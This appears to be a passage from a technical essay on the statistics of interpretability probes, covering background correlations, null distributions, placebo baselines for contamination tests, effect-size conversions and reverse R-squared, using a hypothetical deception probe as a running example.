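*The Certainty Bound* (2026) has a related theorem about observational studies that test the ordinary null. If an unmeasured confounder leaves an association that doesn't shrink with more data, a larger sample makes the test less informative about causes. Kording points out that randomisation and similar designs avoid this problem because they don't rely on the association alone.

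### Why a trained probe needs its own background

Kording's formula assumes that background correlations are centred on zero. But training fits a probe's weights to the labels, so its background scores are centred above chance.

Suppose the correlation of each of 1,000 uncorrelated activations with an irrelevant concept is a random draw with a standard deviation of 0.02. The squared correlations add up, so with plenty of training data a probe for a typical irrelevant concept has an R-squared of about 1,000 × 0.0004 = 0.40. Its predictions then correlate with the label at √0.40 = 0.63. With r = 0.63, σ = 0.02 and 10,000 test examples, Kording's formula gives a z of about 33, so a typical irrelevant concept would look exceptional.

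In this example, the R-squared for irrelevant concepts has an average of 0.40 and a standard deviation of about 0.018, so a concept would stand out at 0.45 but not at 0.41. No general formula gives the average and standard deviation for a real network, because they depend on how the activations correlate with one another, how much data the probe gets and how strongly it penalises large weights. The researcher has to measure them by training probes on irrelevant concepts.

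Neuroscientists who decode speech or music from brain signals have a similar problem. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) concludes that each decoder needs its own null distribution, because the decoder shapes the reconstructed signal and so affects the correlation. The paper's null hypothesis is still zero correlation, but the same reasoning applies to a background distribution.

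Searching for the best match also biases scores upward. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) examines scores computed by matching each true factor in a dataset to the learned dimension most correlated with it. These scores rise with the number of dimensions even when the representation is unrelated to the factors, while a cross-validated R-squared stays near zero.

With only a few irrelevant concepts, a researcher can use the mean m and standard deviation s of their scores instead of a ranking. The target's distance from the background is then

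(target score − m) / (s√(1 + 1/K))

The formula includes 1/K because m is itself an estimate. With 20 irrelevant concepts, m = 0.74, s = 0.04 and a target AUROC of 0.80, the distance is 1.46, and a one-sided t-test gives a p-value of about 0.08. This version assumes the scores are normally distributed, so it works badly when many of them are close to the maximum of 1.

### Random concepts and negative controls

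Image researchers were using random concepts before most of the work on language-model probes. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which measures how much a concept such as stripes matters to an image classifier's output. The researchers trained a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations for striped images from those for random images, which gives a direction for stripes. The TCAV score for zebras is the share of zebra images for which a small step in that direction raises the network's score for "zebra".

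Kim and colleagues noticed that a random set of images also produces a direction. They therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times, against a new set of random images each time, and used a t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5. Researchers later also began to train directions that separate one random set from another, and to compare the concept's average score with that of those random directions (*Explaining Explainability*, 2024).

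Repeated training brings back Meehl's problem, because a researcher can make almost any concept significant by running the training more times, without collecting new images of the concept. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 500 runs has a standard error of 0.0045, and an average of 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5.

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, tested TCAV on concepts and classes that seemed unrelated, pairing colours with aprons and textures with great white sharks. Every test was significant, even after correction for multiple testing. Their own method, which builds a null distribution by shuffling the concept labels among the images, gave false positives in 5% of the colour tests and 13% of the texture tests, and in none after correction. They attribute TCAV's results to its t-test, which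 they say underestimates how widely the scores of random directions vary. Their method also measures sensitivity differently, so the change of test may not explain the whole improvement. It is also unknown whether the classifier ignores colour when it recognises an apron.

Random image sets have no theme, so they are closer to random labels than to irrelevant concepts. Meehl's kind of background for stripes would come from other natural concepts, such as brickwork, foliage and fog.

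Epidemiologists use *negative controls*, which are either outcomes that the suspected cause could not plausibly affect or exposures that could not plausibly affect the outcome under study. If people who take vitamins also had fewer burglaries, something about their circumstances would probably explain both, and might explain their better health too. *Leveraging specificity for causal inference in observational studies* (2025) uses many exposures and outcomes together. It writes the observed association between exposure k and outcome p as

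Γₖₚ = βₖₚ + δₖαₚ

where β is the causal effect, and δ and α are the strengths with which a hidden confounder acts on the exposure and the outcome. Suppose exposure 1 has no effect on outcome 2, and exposure 2 has no effect on either outcome. Then the confounding between exposure 1 and outcome 1 is

δ₁α₁ = Γ₁₂Γ₂₁ / Γ₂₂

For example, if Γ₁₂ is 0.06, Γ₂₁ is 0.08 and Γ₂₂ is 0.04, the confounding is 0.12. An observed association of 0.20 between exposure 1 and outcome 1 would then include a causal effect of 0.08. Researchers don't know which pairs lack an effect, so the method is to try all of them and assume that most lack one. That assumption is reasonable in genetics, where real effects are often rare, but harder to defend in a language model, which may represent a great many concepts.

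A negative control is useful only if it is subject to the same confounders as the result it is meant to check. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), which discusses false positives in AI-assisted science, warns that a clean control may not exist and that a badly designed one can inflate the baseline. It also stresses that a baseline applies only to the kind of data it was measured on. If a researcher tests a deception probe on a new dataset, the probes for irrelevant concepts must also be tested on a new dataset.

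### Similarity scores between models

Some recent work recalibrates comparisons between whole models. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, models' representations become more alike as the models become more capable, even when one model processes images and the other text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that two common practices inflate the evidence for this hypothesis. Some similarity measures give unrelated representations a positive score when there are many dimensions and few examples. Researchers also report the best match among all pairs of layers from the two models, which favours deeper models.

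Their correction shuffles the pairing between images and texts, recomputes the similarity, and takes roughly the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores as a threshold τ. The calibrated score is

(observed − τ) / (maximum − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below τ. If the observed score is the best of many layer pairs, every shuffle also keeps its best layer pair.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 matched images and texts. One popular measure, linear CKA, compares the overall pattern of similarities among the inputs. Its scores correlated with the language model's capability at 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. A second measure counts how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. Chance overlap had little effect on this measure, since unrelated models would share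 only about 1% of neighbours.

The null hypothesis is still that the two representations are unrelated, so the calibration doesn't remove crud. The two models' nearest neighbours might overlap largely because both models separate animals from buildings. Shuffling texts only among images of the same broad subject would be a harder test, similar to shuffling labels within a position.

### A placebo baseline in a contamination test

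The contamination study *Excess Separability*, by Florian Braun, shows that a result can depend heavily on the uncertainty in its baseline. Braun trains probes to separate suspect questions, which a model may have seen in training, from reference questions it did not see. But the probes will use any difference between the two sets. On WikiMIA, a dataset that separates older text from newer text, a classifier with no access to the tested model was about 86% accurate.

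Braun first considered subtracting the accuracy of such a surface classifier from the probe's. In simulations with no contamination, this gave false positives between 3% and 99% of the time, depending on how many features the surface classifier had. The final protocol measures how probe accuracy changes with depth. It trains a probe at every layer and takes a weighted sum of the accuracies, with weights that add up to zero, so adding the same amount to every layer's accuracy doesn't change the result.

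Surface differences can also be easier to read at some depths than at others, so the protocol needs a baseline for the whole profile. It gets one from a placebo comparison:

1. Collect twice as many reference questions as suspect questions, and use half of them for the main comparison.
2. Split the other half into two groups by a surface property, called the key, that the analyst chooses.
3. Adjust the split until the groups are about as easy to separate at the embedding layer as the suspect and reference questions are. The embedding layer reflects only the words, so this matches the two comparisons on surface predictability.
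4. Train the same probes on the two placebo groups. The model saw neither group in training, so any pattern across the layers comes from surface differences.
5. Subtract the placebo accuracy from the real accuracy at each layer, and take the weighted sum of what remains.

To get a p-value, Braun shuffles the "suspect" and "reference" labels many times and retrains the probes each time. Resampling the questions while keeping the trained probe fixed would miss the variation from training. In simulations, keeping the probe fixed gave false-positive rates of up to 8.7%, compared with at most 2.5% for retraining. The placebo also lowered the false-positive rate, from 72% to 5% in one simulation where surface differences became easier to read with depth.

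In six comparisons on two small Pythia models, accuracy in the placebo profiles varied between layers by 3 to 29 percentage points, and it varied most where the two sets of text differed most. The four comparisons with well-matched texts showed no sign of contamination. The protocol was inconclusive for WikiMIA because the texts were too different.

The most revealing test used models with 1.4 billion parameters that another team had deliberately contaminated by adding a random part of PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, to their training data. The team repeated each included question either 7 or 50 times. Because the selection was random, the included and withheld questions differed only by chance, and the surface classifier was at most 51.5% accurate.

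| Copies in training | Text given to the probe | p, baseline treated as exact | Baseline's standard deviation relative to the null's | p, baseline's variance included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full record | 0.210 | 1.30 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 1.56 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full record | 0.0075 | 1.31 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 1.30 | 0.803 |

The third row may not be a real detection, although its p-value would still be 0.03 after a Bonferroni correction for four tests. Fifty copies should leave a stronger trace than 7, but they gave a weaker result. With the same 7 copies, giving the probe only the question reversed the sign of the effect. The result was also not significant without the placebo correction.

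The placebo baseline depends on a random split, and shuffling the labels doesn't account for that randomness. When Braun recomputed the baseline with eight random seeds, it varied more than the null distribution did in all four tests. Adding this variation to the null raised the p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. A rough calculation gives a similar increase. If the null has a standard deviation of 1 and the baseline 1.31, their combined standard deviation is √(1 + 1.31²) = 1.65. A p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a result 2.43 standard deviations above the null's average. Dividing by 1.65 gives about 1.48, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07.

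Kording's formula also adds a second variance under the square root, but its σ is the spread of real correlations across a field, whereas the variance here is uncertainty about a single baseline. A researcher who compares a concept with one carefully matched placebo has to add this uncertainty separately. A ranking among many irrelevant concepts already includes it if the researcher draws a new sample and trains a new probe for each concept.

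The corrected figure is approximate. Calculating it requires assuming that the baseline's errors follow a bell curve and are independent of the main comparison, although the two share some questions. Eight seeds also give only a rough estimate of the spread. The figure doesn't show that the model has no trace of the PIQA questions. Braun gives no verdict for that test.

### Who decides what is irrelevant

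The researcher usually picks the irrelevant concepts, and could make almost any target look special by picking ones that are hard to decode. Pfau and colleagues limited this choice in the colour test by taking the first class in the dataset's label order that seemed unrelated to colour. Deciding what seems unrelated is still a judgement, but a reader can check it. Researchers could also publish the list before training any probes, draw concepts at random from an existing catalogue, or let someone who doubts the hypothesis choose them.

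The analyst has the same freedom in the contamination study when choosing the key that splits the reference questions. In simulations, replacing a good key with a poor one lowered the chance of detecting real contamination from 83% to 45% without producing extra false positives, so Braun calls the failure benign. The PIQA result is a reason for caution, because a poor key also makes the baseline noisier, and that noise can be mistaken for a finding if the null doesn't account for it. A key also can't always produce the match the protocol needs. For one of the PIQA tests, the closest placebo split reached 49.7% accuracy at the embedding layer, against 51.5% for the real comparison.

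Which concepts count as irrelevant also depends on the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that a model represents deception, then emotion, negation and fiction are irrelevant in that they aren't part of it, but they are also the properties that a deception probe is most likely to detect by mistake. Using weather, tense and punctuation instead would give a lower background level and an easier test. Reporting closely and distantly related concepts separately lets readers see which comparison the target concept passed.

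Even a high-ranking probe may detect something other than its intended concept. Suppose again that a model represents emotion but not deception, and the deceptive statements in the data are more emotional. The deception probe may outscore the probes for nearly every irrelevant concept on the list because emotion is unusually easy to decode. Klein gives a simple proof that a good score can't rule this out. Let T be 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and let N do the same for a nuisance feature. The score T + 0.5N is at least 1 for every positive example and at most 0.5 for every negative one, so its AUROC is a perfect 1, the same as for T alone.

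To test for this, researchers can name the nuisance feature and change it while keeping the concept fixed. Klein did so with probes that distinguish surgeons' biographies from nurses'. Changing only the person's gender moved the scores of equally accurate probes by 9% to 42% of the gap between the two occupations. Edits like these are useful for checking the few strong influences that researchers can name, whereas a background distribution helps account for the many weak ones that nobody has listed.

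### Irrelevant concepts that the model represents

A model can represent a concept well even if the concept is irrelevant to the hypothesis. For example, tracking tense and topic helps a language model predict text. If the background contains many such concepts, it becomes wider, and a concept that the model does represent may not stand out.

Geneticists have seen the same effect when they judge a single gene's result against the spread of results across thousands of genes. In simulations, *Sources of variation in false discovery rate estimation include sample size, correlation* found that this spread grew as more of the genes truly differed between the groups. Researchers could easily mistake this increase for an effect of correlations among genes.

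The loss of sensitivity can be large. Suppose that the model truly represents 20% of the irrelevant concepts, whose correlations have a standard deviation of 0.3, and that the other 80% have background correlations with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard deviation of the whole set is then 0.16, which raises the correlation needed for significance from about 0.19 to 0.31. Ranking the concepts also becomes less sensitive. If the model represents 20 of 99 irrelevant concepts about as well as it represents deception, deception will typically rank 11th out of 100, with a p-value of 0.11. Estimating the spread from the middle of the distribution reduces the influence of the strongly represented concepts, but it helps only if they are a minority.

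Removing the high-scoring concepts from the list would make the background look too small. It is better to state the claim clearly. "The model represents deception" may be true even if the model represents tense and weather equally well. But if it represents most concepts people can name, we could already expect it to represent deception before training the probe, so the probe's success adds little evidence. The comparison tests more directly whether deception is special, for instance whether training gave the model an unusually clear signal of its own dishonesty.

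*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes an asymmetric rule for the related claim that particular information inside a model affects how the model explains its own answers. A positive result must pass a specificity control, but passing isn't sufficient to establish the claim. A negative result means only that the claim is "not established". The same rule suits a deception probe that ranks 11th out of 100, because its score doesn't show whether the model represents deception.

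## What counts as a large effect in probing

Ranking a probe's score against scores for irrelevant concepts shows whether it is unusual, but not whether it is high. Researchers report probe scores on several scales, so comparing two studies often requires converting their scores to a common scale.

### Converting between scales

Take a yes-or-no concept that half the examples have, and suppose the scores in each half follow bell curves of equal width. The standardised difference, known as Cohen's d, is the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within a group. If r is the correlation between score and label, then

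d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

accuracy = Φ(d / 2)

where Φ(x) is again the share of a standard bell curve below x. The best cut-off is midway between the averages, so it is d/2 standard deviations from each. The AUROC formula has √2 because it compares two random examples, and their difference varies √2 times as much as one example does.

| r | d | AUROC | Accuracy | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
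| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 54% | 0.01 |
| 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 58% | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 62% | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 1.15 | 0.79 | 72% | 0.25 |
| 0.71 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 84% | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 4.13 | 0.998 | 98% | 0.81 |

The textbook chapter *Effect Sizes* illustrates d = 2 with the difference in height between 21-year-old Dutch men and women, about 13 centimetres. A randomly chosen man is taller than a randomly chosen woman 92% of the time. Psychologists call this the probability of superiority, and it is the same quantity as AUROC.

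The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested treating a d of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. A probe with a d of 0.8 is right only 66% of the time, and many published probes do much better, so these labels hardly distinguish one probe from another.

The conversions are approximate, because real scores rarely follow bell curves. Many probes turn their raw output into a probability, which pushes scores towards 0 and 1 and changes r and d. AUROC doesn't change, because the examples stay in the same order. The value of d also depends on how varied the examples are. Statements built from one template vary less than ordinary text, and if the spread within each group halves while the averages stay the same, d doubles.

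### Unequal classes

The formulas also assume that the two groups are the same size. In *General formulae for transforming Pearson’s r to the scale of Cohen’s d*, Metsämuuronen (2026) shows that a correlation of 0.25 corresponds to a d of 0.52 when the groups are equal, but 1.18 when one group has only 5% of the cases. *Transforming the Area under the Normal Curve (AUC) into Cohen’s d* (Salgado, 2018) provides conversion tables for researchers who start from an AUROC.

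Accuracy is even more sensitive to class sizes. The table shows a probe that separates the groups equally well in two datasets.

| Share of examples with the concept | d | AUROC | r | Always guessing the larger group | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.18 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 50% | 72% |
| 5% | 1.18 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 95% | 95.05% |

The probe looks far more accurate on the rare concept, but it beats guessing by only 0.05 percentage points, and it has to label almost everything negative to do that.

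One correction is Cohen's kappa, which *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) recommends as an effect size for classifiers:

kappa = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Here chance is the accuracy of a classifier that assigns its labels at random in the same proportions. Dividing a gain by the room for improvement can change a comparison a lot. Elazar and colleagues' probe for named entities beat the most common label by 7.4 points, and their probe for phrase beginnings beat it by 25.8, more than three times as much. The first probe had only 13.9 points to gain and the second had 40.7, so they achieved 53% and 63% of the possible improvement.

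### A Z score is not an effect size

A Z score or t statistic grows with the sample size even if the effect stays the same, as in the earlier example of a correlation of 0.05. *Effect Sizes* describes a Facebook experiment on 310,000 people in which removing some positive posts from their news feeds lowered the share of positive words in their own posts. The t statistic was −5.63, but d was only 0.02.

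*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), a study of how the data used in later training change a language model's responses, reports both d and z for each comparison. It uses d to measure practical size and z to measure the strength of the evidence.

A probe's Z score against random networks depends on how much those networks' scores vary, so it isn't an effect size. The place-name probe beat randomised networks by 25 standard deviations with only a modest lead in R-squared, because the random networks' scores were so similar. A Z score against irrelevant concepts has less of this problem, since the spread of their true scores doesn't vanish as the data grow. But it still measures how unusual the target is, and two concepts with the same Z score can have very different accuracies.

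*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to report the uncertainty of every result, as clinical trials do. An effect size with a confidence interval shows how strong the association is and how precisely the researcher has measured it.

### Why psychology's 0.10 does not transfer

Psychologists dispute Ferguson and Heene's cut-off of 0.10 even for surveys, where a correlation compares two variables fixed in advance. A probe's score instead comes from the best direction that training could find in the whole representation. That direction can combine many weak correlations, so the background can be far above 0.10, and how far depends on the network and the probe.

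Kutluozen and colleagues trained linear probes on the representations of DINOv3, a family of image models from Meta, to locate people and animals in drawings. They also probed the same architectures with random weights. These untrained networks reached an average R-squared of 0.45 with 384 dimensions, 0.66 with 768 and 0.74 with 1,024. An R-squared of 0.66 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81, eight times psychology's cut-off. The largest model also has more layers, so width may not be the only reason for the increase.

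The probe's penalty on large weights affected the results as much as the network did. The random network with 768 dimensions scored 0.33 with a fixed penalty and 0.66 with a tuned one. Its activations varied much less than the trained network's, so the probe needed large weights to read them, which the penalty discouraged. The trained network's score barely changed (0.88 fixed, 0.91 tuned). Tuning therefore cut the apparent benefit of training from 0.55 to 0.25.

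More training data raises the background too, as in the earlier calculation with 1,000 weakly correlated activations.

Even without a trained probe, no single cut-off works for every model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured the cosine similarity between random directions drawn to match the variation in each model's activations. The 95th percentile was 0.26 in OLMo-3, 0.90 in Llama-3.1 and 0.995 in Qwen2.5. Two concept directions with a cosine of 0.5 would be unusually similar in OLMo-3 but not in the other two. This is because a single activation accounts for 59% of the variance in Qwen and 32% in Llama, so most random directions point largely along it. The main remedy is to rescale every activation to the same variance.

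The background also changes from token to token. Reblitz-Richardson tested how much of a direction lies within a small set of directions for moral concepts. At the token where OLMo-3 is about to answer, moral directions left out of that set scored between 0.40 and 0.47, while the 95th percentile for random directions was 0.557. Activations at that token vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, so even unrelated directions overlap. A low score there is not evidence that a direction is unrelated to morality, because moral directions also score below the random 95th percentile.

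### Proposed norms

Interpretability has no accepted norm for what counts as a large probing effect. Barez and colleagues report that the field's methods use incompatible metrics, which makes progress hard to measure. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems for statisticians, finds no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete or will generalise. Zhu and colleagues recommend using enough test data to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two probes, but that is a norm for sample size rather than effect size.

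The nearest thing to a norm for effect size comes from Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, who proposes reading every probe score between two reference points. The floor is the score that a classifier or regression gets from simple features of the input. The ceiling is the best score anyone could get from the whole input. The probe's result is then the share of the gap, or headroom, that it covers:

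(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Reporting a probe's score as a share of the headroom can reverse a conclusion. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies and probed them for a quantity they need in order to weight the studies. On a new kind of data, the probe's R-squared fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but its share of the headroom rose from 78% to 82%. The ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47 because the new data contained less information about the quantity. R-squared alone would have suggested that the networks no longer represented the quantity as well.

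Garg also calculated floors for well-known language-model probes. These floors use only features of the input, such as short character sequences or, for the board game Othello, which player placed each disc. All scores in the table are accuracies except the one for New York, which is an R-squared.

| What the probe predicts | Floor | Published probe |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 |
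| Othello board, as the current player's and opponent's discs | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Othello board, as black and white discs | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Location of places within New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 |
| Age, gender, education and class of a chatbot's user | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 |

The probes for user attributes have some of the highest scores in the table but are among the weakest evidence. The conversations came from role-play written to reveal those attributes, so the words alone were enough to identify them. The model may still represent its users, but these scores can't establish that it does. The truth probe is much more convincing because it was trained on number comparisons and tested on translations, where wording learned from the comparisons was no help.

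A very large effect can be a warning sign. *Effect Sizes* discusses a study in which judges granted parole to about 65% of prisoners after a break and almost none just before the next one. The d is about 2, which is too large for hunger or fatigue to be a plausible cause, and later researchers found that the order of the cases was not random. Similarly, the floor for truth within two datasets of number comparisons was between 0.97 and 0.99, so even a near-perfect probe on those datasets is barely above the floor.

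Garg's method sets no threshold for a large share of the headroom, and the share becomes unstable when the headroom is small. With a floor of 0.97 and a ceiling of 1, a rise of 0.01 in the probe's score adds 33 percentage points to its share. For the language-model probes, Garg could not estimate a ceiling and mostly assumed a perfect score, which can only understate the share. The floor also removes only what simple features of the input reveal. If a deception probe detects emotion in the text that a character count misses, any score it gains from the correlation between emotion and deception still counts toward its share.

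Psychologists who work with very large samples have mostly given up on a universal cutoff for a large effect. Dick, Comer and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful Associations Redux*, advise researchers to define the smallest effect that would matter for their question, then test whether the result exceeds it. In probing, that might mean deciding beforehand that a deception probe must beat the best text-only classifier by 0.05 AUROC. Researchers would need to justify the 0.05, but readers could dispute it before seeing the result.

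### Predicting the representation from the concept

All these scores measure how well someone can predict a concept from a representation. A high score is compatible with two very different situations. The concept may account for most of the differences between representations, or it may lie along one faint direction among hundreds. To tell these apart, Kutluozen and colleagues also predict in the other direction, from the concepts to the representation:

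reverse R² = 1 − (squared error in predicting the representation) / (total variance of the representation)

They took the idea from *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), which used it to compare image models with monkeys' brains. Predictions between two monkeys' brains worked about equally well in both directions, but predictions between models and monkeys' brains did not.

Suppose a representation has 100 uncorrelated dimensions with equal variance, and two of them encode the two numbers of interest. A probe reads both numbers perfectly, so the ordinary, or forward, R-squared is 1. But the numbers explain only 2% of the representation's variance, so the reverse R-squared is 0.02.

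Reverse R-squared has a ceiling, because a linear function of two numbers can vary along at most two dimensions. For r independent concepts, the ceiling is the share of variance in the representation's r largest principal components. In the example, the ceiling is also 2%, so the two numbers explain as much variance as any two numbers could. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore report both the reverse R-squared and the fraction of the ceiling it reaches.

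They also use two other measures, *spectral concentration* and *transfer*. Spectral concentration measures whether the concepts line up with the largest components. The researcher rescales the top r components to equal variance, then averages the share of each one's variance that the concepts linearly predict. Transfer measures whether a probe trained on images in one visual style still works on images in another, as it should if the network encodes the concept the same way in both.

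In their simulation with two hidden numbers, random networks matched trained ones on forward R-squared from a width of about 100. But at a width of 1,024, the reverse R-squared was about 0.2 for the random network, 0.78 for one trained to report the numbers, and 0.99 for one trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Reading a number from a direction with little variance takes large weights, so the penalty favors networks in which the two numbers account for most of the variance.

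The other measures separated the networks less reliably. The random network's spectral concentration rose from 0.16 at a width of 4 to 0.71 at 1,024. At that width, a probe on the random network also had an R-squared of 0.89 on hidden numbers outside the probe's training range.

To test real models, Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 scenes in each of two styles, one underwater and one in the Wild West. Each scene has four people and two animals, whose positions give 12 numbers to predict. They tested six pretrained image transformers, four of which are in the table. In each cell, the first figure is for the pretrained model and the second is for the same architecture with random weights.

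| Model | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Correlation in the other style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
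| CLIP, base | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

Pretraining less than doubled the forward R-squared but raised the reverse R-squared roughly tenfold. Even so, positions accounted for well under half of the variance they could have. The largest DINOv3 model had a higher forward R-squared than the smallest but a lower reverse R-squared, presumably because a larger model represents more things besides position. On 20,000 celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes, pretrained models reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling and random ones 7% to 11%.

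The result reversed on 3D Shapes, a collection of simpler pictures that show one object in a plain room. CLIP's reverse R-squared there was 0.15 when pretrained and 0.90 with random weights. The object's size and the scene's colours account for most of the differences between the pictures, and raw pixels give 0.84, so a random network that stays close to its input can score high. The comparison also depended on how the researchers turned the factors into numbers. For DINOv3 on 3D Shapes, the gap between pretrained and random networks went from −0.56 to +0.08 when they stopped coding cyclic factors, such as angles, as points on a circle.

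### A useful feature may carry little variance

According to Kutluozen and colleagues, a low score rules out only a strong form of linear representation, in which the chosen concepts dominate the network's variance. A network could still represent a concept along a curve, along a direction with little variance, or along a direction that also encodes other features.

Such features can matter to what a network computes. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network trained to compute two features of its input, an easy one that is a linear function of the input and a hard one that is highly nonlinear. The network computed both perfectly on new examples, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. By reverse R-squared, the easy feature would look ten times as important.

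This is partly because networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned first take up more variance. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reports the original experiments, warns that sparse autoencoders may share this bias because their training favors reconstructing whatever varies most.

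Kutluozen and colleagues have not yet tried reverse R-squared on language models, where one activation can hold most of the variance. In Qwen2.5, one activation holds 59% of it, so a concept unrelated to that activation couldn't score above 0.41. Rescaling the activations would remove this limit.

Reverse R-squared doesn't remove crud either. In the earlier example of a model that represents emotion but not deception, the two labels correlate at 0.6. If emotion explains 10% of the representation's variance, deception will appear to explain 0.6² × 10% = 3.6%, even though it contributes nothing itself. Like a probe's accuracy, reverse R-squared needs to be compared with the values for irrelevant concepts.

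### What each number answers

| Reported quantity | Question it answers | What else can make it large |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | How well can a probe predict the label? | Anything that correlates with the label |
| Gain over the best surface classifier | How much better is the probe than the wording alone? | A weak surface classifier, or a related concept that the network represents |
| Gain over a random-weight baseline | How much easier did training make the label to read? | Learning a related concept, or a penalty that handicaps the random network |
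| Rank in the background distribution | Is the concept easier to read than irrelevant ones? | A poor choice of irrelevant concepts, or one related concept that is very easy to read |
| Reverse R-squared | How much of the representation's variance goes with the concept? | A concept that dominates the input, or a correlation with one that does |

The raw score alone is the least informative of these measures for a claim that a network represents deception, and the rank comes closest to testing that claim against the crud factor. A user who just wants a detector may need only the raw score and the gain over a text classifier.

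Gains are hard to compare when they start from different levels. A rise in AUROC from 0.75 to 0.80 adds 0.24 to d, but a rise from 0.94 to 0.99 adds 1.09. It is therefore better to report both scores than only the difference.

A gain also depends on how much effort went into the baseline. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether probes on a sparse autoencoder's latents predict concepts better than probes on the activations themselves. Their baselines were five standard methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks. For each of 113 datasets, they chose the method that did best on validation data and reported its AUROC on separate test data. When they added autoencoder probes to the options, these were selected for 14 datasets, and average test AUROC fell slightly.

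An earlier team had reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes, using one dataset and taking each latent's highest value over all the tokens in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the reason for this advantage. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, autoencoder probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder probes used the highest value over all tokens while the baselines still used only the last one. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use every token, through a probe that learns which ones to weight. More than half of the apparent wins therefore came from giving the autoencoder probes more of the text. These win rates also don't measure how large each win was.

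Some individual latents scored well for the wrong reasons. One distinguished human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUROC of 0.82, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54 if the classes are balanced and the scores follow bell curves. It responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation, and in that dataset ChatGPT's texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. An ordinary probe had learned the same shortcut. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it was most active on punctuation.

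## Tests that a background correlation would fail

Meehl's remedy for crud was to test a theory with predictions that would probably fail if it were false. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, borrow a similar standard from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail it. A background correlation alone can make a probe beat chance, so beating chance is not a severe test. A severe test requires a result that a background correlation would rarely produce, such as a match between the probe's scores and the model's behaviour, or a particular change in output when a researcher alters the representation.

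### Properties that the training task did not need

If probe scores reflected what a network uses, the score for a property should be lower in a network that has no use for it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with networks that read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For tense, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense alone could not help a network choose the right answer. This left about 70,000 training pairs. They trained a second network on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both networks for tense. They did the same for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural.

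The table gives the probes' accuracy, in percent, for a network that averages its representations over the sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Property varied in training | Property held constant | Varied, no pretrained word vectors | Constant, no pretrained word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
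| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding the property constant made almost no difference to the probe scores. The scores fell sharply when the networks started from random word vectors, so much of the information came from word vectors that another method had already learned from text. Even with random vectors, the scores stayed above chance by about the same amount whether or not the property was held constant.

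The property was not perfectly constant, since the automatic labels agreed with the probing labels on only 88% to 89% of sentences. A network might also have needed the tense or number of other words in the sentence. Ravichander and colleagues avoided both problems with an artificial task. They trained networks to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. The "c" had no connection with the answer, but a probe detected it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information.

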